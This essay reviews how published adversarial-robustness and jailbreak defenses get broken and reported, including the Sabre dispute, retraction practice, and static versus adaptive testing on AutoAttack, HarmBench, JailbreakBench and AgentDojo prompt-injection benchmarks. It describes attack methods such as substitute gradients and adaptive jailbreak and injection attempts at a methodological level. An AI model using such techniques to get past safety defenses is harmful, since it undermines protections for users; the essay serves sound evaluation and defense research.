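Panfilov and colleagues propose that defenses should have to withstand automated attacks, a requirement that could prevent arguments about dates. A conference could name the required attack tools a few months before its deadline so that authors knew what to run. But defenders could then tune their methods to resist the named tools, so reviewers would still need to be free to cite other attacks.

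## How attacks get published and how the record is corrected

Reviewers can cite an attack only once someone has published it, and conferences often won't accept a paper that breaks only one defense. The researcher may have to wait until they have broken several more, or may release the attack as a preprint or blog post that no reviewer has checked. The original defense paper usually stays in the proceedings unchanged.

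### Why breaks come in groups

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues write that academics typically don't see breaking one defense as a "research contribution". Attack papers instead tend to describe a new way for defenses to fail and show it in many defenses at once. Their examples are studies of ten defenses in 2017, eight in 2018 (by the original count), thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. Nasr and colleagues did the same with twelve language-model defenses.

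There is a reasonable case for this preference. When Athalye's team found masked gradients in seven defenses, other researchers learned what to look for in the next one. They learn very little from an attack that works because of a coding mistake in one defense. But someone deciding whether to use that defense still needs to know that it fails.

When attackers wait to publish several breaks together, they can add months to how long a defense appears to last. Suppose one weak defense comes out each month, and an attacker breaks each within a week but holds the results until there are thirteen. The first break then goes unpublished for twelve months, and the average break for six. If the attacker published each break immediately, every defense would appear to last no more than a week.

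Real attackers probably don't hold back breaks to this extent. The 2020 team chose its thirteen defenses from papers that were already out and finished the work in two months, so holding back the early results added two months at most. The longer delay came before the work began. The sparse Fourier defense, for example, was so easy to break that a paper about it alone would have had little chance of being accepted at a conference, which may be why it lasted until the group study.

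Researchers are more likely to give a prominent defense its own attack paper than to wait and cover it with several others. Such papers broke adversarial logit pairing after four months and circuit breakers after one month. Researchers presumably chose these defenses because they were well known, so the short intervals don't show how quickly a lesser-known defense would be broken if conferences welcomed papers that break only one defense.

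There may also be too few people who want to break published defenses. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) wrote that he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He thought hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do the same work, and he was surprised that dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next image defense accepted at one of four big security conferences before he posted his own attack. He left out the machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such defenses.

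### Preprints and blog posts

Most attackers don't wait for a conference to publish their results. Tramèr and colleagues made their breaks of thirteen defenses public in February 2020. Tramèr gave a talk on them at a USENIX event in August, and the group presented the paper at NeurIPS on December 9, 293 days after Carlini's blog post about it. If they had kept the results private until NeurIPS, all thirteen defenses would have appeared to last almost ten months longer. The break of *k*-winners-take-all would have come more than seven months after the conference where that defense appeared, instead of two months before it.

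Conferences mostly tolerate early release, but NeurIPS warns that "aggressive advertising" of a submission may violate its anonymity rules. A researcher who submits an attack to NeurIPS can therefore post it online, but risks breaking those rules by campaigning to alert everyone who relies on the defense.

A blog post is faster still and doesn't need to contain anything new to science. But in their position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that no independent expert checks a blog or social media post, that the post may disappear, and that the author with more followers can win the argument. The criticized authors also have an advantage because their paper has passed peer review and the criticism hasn't, and they can deny the problem until people lose interest.

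These drawbacks matter less for attacks on image classifiers than for many other criticisms. If an attacker releases the altered pictures, anyone with the defense's code can check that the changes are within the limit and count how many pictures fool the model, without having to trust either side.

Some criticisms never get beyond social media. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because its authors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, believing the field wouldn't value a paper about it. That case isn't about a defense, but a researcher who has broken one obscure defense has much the same choice between posting the result and writing a paper.

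### Telling the authors first

Attackers often show a defense's authors how they broke it before publishing the attack. Tramèr's team did this in 2020, and Carlini did it with the honeypot defense. In software security, advance notice gives a company time to fix its product before criminals learn about the flaw. NeurIPS likewise tells authors who expose a vulnerability in a system to follow the owner's disclosure procedures.

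Few research defenses protect a product that people use, although commercial filters such as Model Armor are an exception. Contacting the authors before publishing an attack is therefore seldom necessary to protect users. For most defenses, the main benefit of early contact is accuracy, because the authors can tell the attacker about a wrong setting or an outdated copy of the code. If they confirm the attack, readers have much better reason to believe it.

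Early contact also has drawbacks for readers, who may keep relying on the defense while the two sides talk. The authors may also change the defense during that time, as the honeypot designers did. The attack then breaks a version they no longer support, and nobody independent has tested the replacement. Both problems arose with a defense called Sabre.

### The Sabre case

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters out some of the frequencies in an image and then reconstructs the image with a neural network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting.

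Carlini noticed that some of Sabre's published results were impossible. The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half its range. Accuracy can't exceed 10% in that case, because the attacker can turn every picture the same solid gray, leaving the classifier to guess among ten digits. In one test, the paper also reported 83% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave a picture alone, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than 83%.

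The authors replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which had raised its accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, doing nothing would have been a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

A mistake in the evaluation code made Sabre look robust. The code replaced the gradient of Sabre's whole filtering and reconstruction step with a substitute, although the real gradient worked much better for attacks. Carlini removed the substitute by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

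When Carlini told the authors, they said the code they had released was incomplete and put out a new version. It contained a step for rounding the color values that the paper hadn't described. The number of decimal places depends on a setting called "eps", which is presumably the attacker's pixel limit. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the code's formula gives zero decimal places, so every pixel becomes fully black or fully white.

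This is a big change to the defense. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. The attacker can influence only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which in MNIST are mostly along the edges of the pen strokes. Rounding also hides the slope, and this time the evaluation lacked the substitute it needed. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and broke the new version.

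The Sabre researchers said they had left the rounding step out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to the method and space was limited. Carlini replied that if Sabre needed the rounding to be secure, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the attack on the original code had already broken Sabre.

The authors then told Carlini that the new version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks he emailed them six times asking for the code or a description of the adjustment. He also asked the symposium's program chairs for help. He got neither the code nor the description, and on May 6 he published the blog post and a paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the technical details of the attacks.

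The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy opened two weeks later, on May 20 (*Accepted Papers*, 2024). Diallo presented Sabre on the second day. On May 27 the Sabre authors supplied the missing code, which changed roughly 300 lines and again included components that the paper didn't describe. Carlini broke this version by disabling a single line. The Sabre authors made further changes up to June 4. The final version of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, from July 1, describes four breaks, each made by editing one line, and includes the Sabre authors' full reply.

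Carlini published his attack on Sabre 14 days before the conference, so the defense's lifespan measured from the conference was −14 days. He had broken the original code at least six weeks before publishing, so contacting the authors first let the public believe in the defense for at least six weeks longer. But because he waited, readers also learned that the authors no longer stood by the code they had released. If he had published in March, the authors could have dismissed his attack as a break of unfinished code. Still, six weeks is a long time to wait for code when the paper has already been accepted. Attackers could avoid this by naming a publication date in their first message.

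*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* also discusses the comparison between Sabre and ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in February 2020, more than four years before Diallo presented Sabre. Both methods remove part of the image and rebuild it, which is meant to destroy the attacker's changes. Because ME-Net was already broken, doing better than it is very weak evidence that Sabre works. The earlier break also gave reviewers a reason to ask how Sabre avoided ME-Net's failure, and no concurrent-work rule would have prevented them from asking.

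Carlini was reluctant to criticize volunteer reviewers in public, and several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. He went ahead because he thought the errors were obvious enough for any qualified reviewer to catch. The impossible accuracy figures support his view, since a reviewer could have spotted them without running any code, but the coding mistake was much easier to miss.

### When the attack is wrong

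Attackers make mistakes too, and one mistake went uncorrected for more than two and a half years. Stochastic activation pruning was one of the six ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues said they had broken completely. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reported that they had attacked a faulty reimplementation, which was weaker than the real defense, and that their attack didn't work on the correct version. A new attack using a substitute gradient then reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%.

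The defense did fail, but later than usually reported. It appeared to have been broken three days after its acceptance in 2018, but it lasted about 32 months unless someone else published a valid break in between. Researchers were right to distrust it during that time, although their best-known evidence against it was unsound.

The attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a more recent example. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, from January 2025, reports that the original attack changed pixels by as much as 160/255, twenty times the intended limit. When the limit was enforced, the defense kept some robustness. But Zhang and colleagues' corrected attack still reduced accuracy below the published figure, so their main conclusion held.

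A defense's designers are well placed to find errors in an attack on it, because they know how the defense should behave. This is the best argument for contacting them before the attack is published. It is also a reason for readers to give an attack more weight once the designers have had a chance to examine it.

### What happens to a broken paper

Researchers seldom retract or amend a paper after someone breaks its defense. In a talk, Florian Tramèr counted about 40 broken defenses but only one retraction and one amendment. Carlini and colleagues' 2025 count of over thirty peer-reviewed defenses doesn't cover corrections, so it can't show whether they have become more common.

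Diallo and Patras's paper on Sabre seems to be one of those that haven't been corrected. In November 2025 DBLP, a computer science bibliography, still listed it in the 2024 proceedings with no sign of a correction or retraction. A bibliography may not carry such notices, so the paper could have been corrected elsewhere, but a reader who found it through DBLP would see no warning. An AI-written review of their talk, on a website of conference summaries, calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and doesn't mention any of the breaks.

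Machine-learning conferences have few ways to correct a published paper. Schaeffer and colleagues note that journal editors can attach a correction or force a retraction, but the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no equivalent. They have no standing editorial board that could remove a paper, and critics can't attach a notice to it. Authors can withdraw their own work but rarely do, even when they admit a mistake.

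The NeurIPS rules for 2026 offer few ways to correct a published paper. Authors may make minor changes for a short time after the conference. A note about a new attack might count as minor, but the attack would have to appear almost immediately. NeurIPS may also revoke a paper's published status for ethics violations, or if none of its authors presents it in person. Neither ground covers an honest result that turns out to be wrong.

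Authors can update their preprint at any time, and some do, but the conference version still doesn't mention the attack. The IEEE symposium attaches a short public statement to each accepted paper, but the committee writes it before most attacks appear.

A paper may not need to be retracted just because its defense is later broken. Suppose a team reports that its classifier keeps 50% accuracy against a particular set of attacks, and a stronger attack later reduces that to zero. The team's measurements may be correct even though its conclusion is wrong. Retracting the paper would treat an ordinary scientific failure much like misconduct, and might discourage other teams from releasing the code that attackers need. A dated note linking to the attack would be enough to inform readers.

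Sabre is different because its evaluation was faulty. Some of its figures couldn't have been right under any attack, and later versions depended on components the paper didn't describe. At a minimum, such a paper needs corrected results and a full description of the method. Whether it should also be retracted depends on how much of the original claim still holds after the corrections.

Researchers continue to cite work after others have challenged it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as its target, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist. They also mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. Researchers have cited it nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

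These numbers don't measure how many people were misled. A paper can cite a broken defense to attack it or to give the history of an idea, and an influential paper normally has far more citations than any comment on it. Measuring the harm would require reading the citing papers and counting those that rely on the refuted claim. For broken defenses, the most useful papers to count would be those that use one as a baseline, since beating a defense that doesn't work proves very little.

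### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could use it to challenge published papers, including their own, and experts would review the criticism before it appeared. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it addresses. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a pilot to test whether this works.

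They argue that correcting errors after publication is more practical than trying to prevent them. Proving that a paper has a deep flaw usually takes longer than the few weeks reviewers have. A critic working after publication can take as long as necessary and submit to a later conference.

Critics can already submit to the main tracks, where the group studies of broken defenses appeared and a critical re-evaluation of reinforcement learning won an award. But Schaeffer and colleagues say that critiques are harder to get through review, because many reviewers don't care about the criticized work and see no reason to publish a refutation, while others have ties to that work and may oppose the critique. Anonymity is also hard to preserve when the evidence includes public exchanges with the original authors, as it did with Sabre.

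ICLR's public comments are another way to challenge a paper, but Schaeffer and colleagues think they have too little influence. They describe an ICLR 2025 submission that one of them says suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper after a public comment made this accusation, but someone more senior overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a special distinction. This is the critic's account, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that such stories probably have another side.

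Submissions to the new track would have to meet four standards:

- The analysis must be rigorous and give reviewers evidence that they can check.
- The criticism must concern a central claim, method or assumption.
- The paper must aim to improve the scientific record and must not attack the people involved.
- Reviewers should consider how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

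Besides failed replications, the track would cover results that can be reproduced but still support a misleading conclusion, as when a defense stops every attack tested in its paper but the paper claims that it stops attacks in general. Some papers are too vague to refute. InstaHide, a method for hiding private training pictures, claimed to provide privacy without defining it. Carlini complained in 2020 that nobody could claim to break it, since "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break". A defense without a threat model has the same problem, and a critique could point this out without running an attack.

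Schaeffer and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that the main tracks are enough, because they do publish important refutations. The second is that people will send petty or hostile submissions, and possibly organize campaigns against well-known authors. The third is that a refutation can itself be wrong, and they give the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere as an example. They would address the last two by applying the four standards strictly and giving the criticized authors a role in the review.

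That role would need limits. The designers of a defense are often the best people to find a bug in an attack on it, but they also have a strong interest in keeping the attack unpublished. They could answer questions and submit a reply, but not vote. After the Sabre dispute, a conference might also want to require the designers to identify one fixed version of their defense, so that reviewers can decide whether the attack works on it.

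The track would improve credit and visibility more than speed. With one deadline a year and a review as long as NeurIPS 2026's, an attacker would wait more than ten months on average for a decision. Attackers would still need preprints to warn people quickly, and the reviewed version would mainly provide a permanent record that readers of the original paper could find.

Taking the influence of the criticized paper into account might not help much with lesser-known defenses either, because it would favor attacks on famous defenses, which already attract papers. A one-line break of a defense that few people have heard of might still seem too minor to publish. A conference could cover those cases by accepting short attack notes and judging them only on whether the attack works.

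### What conferences offer now

Several smaller outlets already publish work of this kind. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge grew out of an exercise at ICLR 2018 and now holds its own conference. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies and gives them a special certification, although one author reported having to push back hard against indifferent reviewers there. In 2020, workshops called ML Retrospectives invited researchers to correct their own earlier papers. Schaeffer and colleagues respect these efforts but say they get less attention than the big conferences and focus mostly on whether results can be reproduced.

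The closest equivalent at a big conference is the "Negative Results" option on the NeurIPS 2026 submission form, where authors must choose a contribution type. The option is for papers whose main contribution is "in understanding a negative result". NeurIPS gives reviewers separate guidance on applying the usual criteria to each type, and warns that the bar for negative results will be high.

A study that explains why a whole class of defenses fails would fit this description well. Carlini's attacks on Sabre probably wouldn't, because he found the later ones so uninformative that he didn't want to describe them in his blog post. The category also isn't set up to correct the record, since the handbook provides no link from the criticized paper and gives that paper's authors no special role.

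The category may be more useful to people who build defenses. If reviewers count a good explanation of a defense's failure as a contribution, the designers have more reason to test the defense thoroughly and report what they find. Other researchers would also learn which ideas careful teams have tried and abandoned.

No major machine-learning conference appears to have opened a separate refutations track by December 2026. An easier step would be to let researchers link to later attacks from the page OpenReview already keeps for each paper. An editor would need to remove spam and check that each attack addresses the right defense, but the conference could tell readers that a dispute exists without first deciding who is right.

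## What fixed benchmarks measure as attacks improve

Researchers often use a score on a public benchmark as evidence for a new defense, which lets readers compare it with other teams' defenses. Most benchmarks use the same attacks or prompts for years, while attackers keep finding better ones. A correct score can therefore become a poor guide to how well the defense would resist current attacks.

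### Why a score is an upper bound

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A benchmark that runs several attacks counts the pictures that the model labels correctly after all of them, and these include every picture that withstands all permitted changes:

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tested

In a small example, three attacks try to fool a model on ten pictures that it normally labels correctly.

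| Attack | Pictures it fools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 7 | 90% |
| A, B and C together | 1 to 7 | 30% |

No single attack brings accuracy below 60%, but an attacker who can try all three brings it to 30%. A fourth attack might succeed on picture 8 and lower accuracy to 20%. Averaging the three scores would give 70%, which overstates accuracy against an attacker who can try all three. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, made the mistake of averaging.

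The inequality reverses for attack success rates on language models. If a fixed set of jailbreaks gets a harmful answer to 5% of forbidden requests, and the benchmark judges the answers correctly, then the best possible attacker succeeds on at least 5% of those requests and possibly all of them.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each defense. It combines four attacks:

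- Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when too few of them raise the loss, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims for nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so a masked gradient can't mislead it.

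The new loss in targeted Auto-PGD deals with the trick behind defensive distillation, which made a network's logits about a hundred times larger. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct label and 8 and 5 for the next two. The correct label gets a probability of 88%, and PGD has a slope to follow. If all three are a hundred times larger, the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the slope disappears. In its simplest form, the new loss is

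−(*z*_correct − *z*_best wrong) / (*z*_largest − *z*_third largest)

For the original logits this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so the attack still works.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent defense papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure was within 0.03 points of the one from an attack that required much more computation.

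One of the 49 used *k*-winners-take-all, but in a different network from the one Tramèr's team broke. It kept 40% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 32% under the targeted version. FAB had no effect. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, compared with a published 52.4%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack uses each model's gradient, but it is a static attack because it follows the same procedure for every defense. Sabre's designers mistook it for an adaptive attack. Ensemble Everything Everywhere withstood AutoAttack, but an attack designed specifically for that defense later broke it.

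### How RobustBench handles better attacks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its maintainers run the test themselves. A new entry needs a public paper, which can be a preprint, and the model's weights. Croce and colleagues exclude three types of defense:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that use thermometer encoding;
- models that make random choices when classifying a picture;
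- models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture.

Most such defenses only make gradient attacks harder, and testing them properly takes a custom attack. The rules therefore make the scores more dependable by leaving out the defenses that are hardest to test. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, even though it comes with a proof of robustness.

The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and anyone can submit a stronger attack. The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because such a drop suggests a masked gradient. The *k*-winners-take-all model prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the model's accuracy fell from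 18.5% to 7.4%.

Several later entries added a component to a model already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal activity. Another defense adds a neural ODE block, which processes the picture by solving an equation. The table uses figures from the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes.

| Added component | Test set | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
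|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to add 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but each modified model did slightly worse than the original under the better attack. The attacks were simple. For MeanSparse, the attacker used a substitute gradient, a technique from 2018. For the neural ODE block, the attacker also tried adversarial examples made for the original model. The automatic warning appears on the neural ODE entry but on none of the three MeanSparse entries.

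Such large corrections are rare. Only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models have a best known accuracy more than half a point below their AutoAttack score, and all four contain an unusual component. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's upper bound may be close to the true value, but the gaps may also be small because outsiders have attacked those networks less.

In April 2026, neither leaderboard had an entry from a paper later than 2024. The top CIFAR-10 score had risen from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024 and had not risen since. The leaderboard doesn't show whether progress stalled or researchers turned to language models and stopped submitting.

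### Three benchmarks for language models

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled 510 forbidden requests, 110 of which include an image. They used GPT-4 to summarize four AI companies' usage policies, then handwrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. Some requests come with background material, such as a voter's profile to use in a misleading personal email, so that a search engine can't easily provide the same help.

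To run HarmBench, a researcher uses an attack to turn each request into one or more prompts. The model answers in up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and a classifier decides whether the answer fulfills the request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 requests for testing and forbid researchers from tuning attacks or defenses on them, but the requests are public, so the rule depends on trusting researchers to follow it.

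JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 forbidden requests, a standard judge and a public archive of jailbreak prompts that researchers can add to. It has become too easy for some models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* found that the requests succeeded only 2.2% of the time even with no defense, and switched to HarmBench because a defense had almost nothing left to improve.

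AgentDojo gives an assistant 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. Each attack test pairs one of these tasks with a malicious one, which the attacker hides in data the assistant reads. A program then checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Rando and colleagues point out that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environment is only a simulation.

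| Benchmark | Fixed parts | Parts researchers can change or extend |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, answer length, classifier | Attack, model, defense, additional requests |
| JailbreakBench | Requests, judge | Attack, model, defense, archive of jailbreaks |
| AgentDojo | Tasks and checking programs in each version | Attack, model, defense, additional tasks |

All three benchmarks allow adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on HarmBench and AgentDojo, but many defense papers test only against known prompts or an attack algorithm that wasn't adapted to the defense. The main weakness is therefore in how researchers use the benchmarks. If a paper says only that it "used AgentDojo", readers can't tell how strong the attacker was.

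### Static and adaptive scores compared

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared static and adaptive attacks against seven existing defenses on AgentDojo. For each defense, its authors recorded the highest success rate among five static attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. On a small Qwen model, these highest rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 points. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points.

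The average conceals large differences between the defenses on Qwen.

| Defense | Highest static success | Highest adaptive success |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |

Someone choosing by static score would rank PIGuard far ahead of Prompt Sandwiching. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard let through almost twice as many injections.

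The static attacks ran on 420 test cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because using all 420 would have cost too much. The researchers chose those 40 from cases where an attack had already worked on the undefended model. Even with no defense, the highest success rate rose from 46.2% to 57.5% on Qwen, so part of the gap between the static and adaptive figures does not come from attackers working around a defense.

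The adaptive attacks were also far from the strongest possible. The best one succeeded on only 57.5% of the 40 cases, although at least one simple template had succeeded on each case when the model was undefended. An attacker who combined the methods would have done better, as in the example with ten pictures.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense* makes a fairer comparison by testing fixed prompts and an adaptive attacker on the same 300 HarmBench requests with the same classifier. The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts, within 7 points, and most of the increase came from later attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to an undefended Qwen model, the fixed prompts succeeded on 33. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 70 without seeing the model's answers and on 72 when it could see them. The static score here therefore mostly measured protection against a single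 attempt.

The static test again failed to show which defense was better. On Llama, fixed prompts succeeded 7% of the time against Spotlighting and 8% against a self-reminder, which adds a note about safety after the user's message. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded 31.3% of the time against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the self-reminder.

### The case for keeping a benchmark fixed

Without shared tests, results from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different testing setups in earlier work on automated jailbreaks. With the scoring methods common at the time, changing only the length of the model's answer could move the attack success rate by up to 30 points. A reader could easily have mistaken a drop of that size for a better defense.

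Fixed tests also take little time and expertise to run. RobustBench argues that adaptive tests take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition", since each depends on the defense. A conference short of expert reviewers could still require an AutoAttack score for every image defense that meets RobustBench's rules. Many authors would then discover a weakness in their defense before publishing.

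A bad score on a fixed benchmark is useful evidence, because a defense that lets an old jailbreak through is still vulnerable to it whatever attacks are discovered later. A near-perfect score is much weaker evidence, because the designers may have used the benchmark's attacks to build the defense. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

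A fixed benchmark is therefore useful as a minimum standard. It is less useful for ranking the best defenses, because small differences in their scores may reflect how closely each team worked with the benchmark.

### Commercial models that change without notice

Commercial models create the opposite problem, because the system may change while the test stays the same. Rando and colleagues warn about unannounced model updates, and a company can also change the filters around a model without changing the model itself.

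Suppose a team reports in March that its jailbreak works on 60% of requests to a commercial assistant. In June another team tests the same jailbreak and gets 20%. The company may have blocked that jailbreak, replaced the model or added a filter, or the second team may have made a mistake. Nobody outside the company can tell which, because they can no longer test the March system.

Defense results have the same problem. If a team measures 60% attack success with no defense in March and 20% with its defense in June, it may credit the defense with an improvement that the company made. Testing with and without the defense on the same day avoids this error, but other researchers still can't repeat the test later.

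Companies should fix known weaknesses promptly to protect users, even if this makes research harder. Some companies offer dated versions of their models, which let researchers repeat a test until the company withdraws them. Open-weight models are the safest choice for a result that others need to check, since anyone can keep a copy. But results on an open-weight model may not hold for a commercial product with several layers of protection. Nobody appears to have measured how often unannounced updates have changed published results.

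### Ways to keep scores current

Benchmark maintainers could give each set of attacks a version number and print it with every score. AgentDojo already has numbered versions. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation. RobustBench stores the weights of more than 80 models, so its maintainers could retest them whenever the standard attack changes.

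Updating a list of prompts would work less well for language models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* collected 664 attacks that had beaten defended models. Of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model, only 7% worked when the researchers replayed them once on Llama with the same defense. Because a stored prompt can fail on a new model, maintainers would do better to store and update the program that searches for attacks.

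An expiry date could tell readers when a score needs a new test. The score is an upper bound that remains valid after attacks improve, but readers can no longer assume it is close to the true figure. High scores therefore need an expiry date, and a year might be reasonable given how quickly researchers have broken many defenses. Low robust accuracy on an unchanged model doesn't need one, and neither does a mathematical proof.

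In 2026, NeurIPS asked reviewers of new benchmarks to consider whether the designers had dealt with overfitting and with models reaching the maximum score. It also accepted papers that stress-test existing evaluations. This guidance covers papers about evaluations, so it doesn't stop a defense paper from relying on an old benchmark.

Open contests, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, bring in attackers with ideas that no standard program contains. But a contest shows only what its participants managed before it closed. Croce and colleagues make this criticism of two NeurIPS contests from 2017 and 2018, which could capture only the best defenses of the time. A site with a permanent invitation to submit attacks may receive too few evaluations to stay up to date, as happened to RobustML, an earlier site that relied entirely on volunteers. RobustBench avoids this by running AutoAttack on every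 entry and adding outside attacks when they arrive. Prizes for attacks on neglected entries would improve its coverage.

Regular live tests would be the most useful remedy for commercial models. An independent group could run the same search program every month, publish dated results with the number of attempts, and include an unchanged open-weight model for comparison. A drop in attack success on the commercial model alone would probably mean that the company had improved its system. The group would need to keep some requests private, because a company could block published ones without fixing the underlying weakness.

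Monthly testing would be manageable for small models. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, eight adaptive tests of 300 requests each took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. A monthly test of that size would occupy the card for about a week. Testing large commercial models would take more resources. Ten attempts per request is also still a modest attack.
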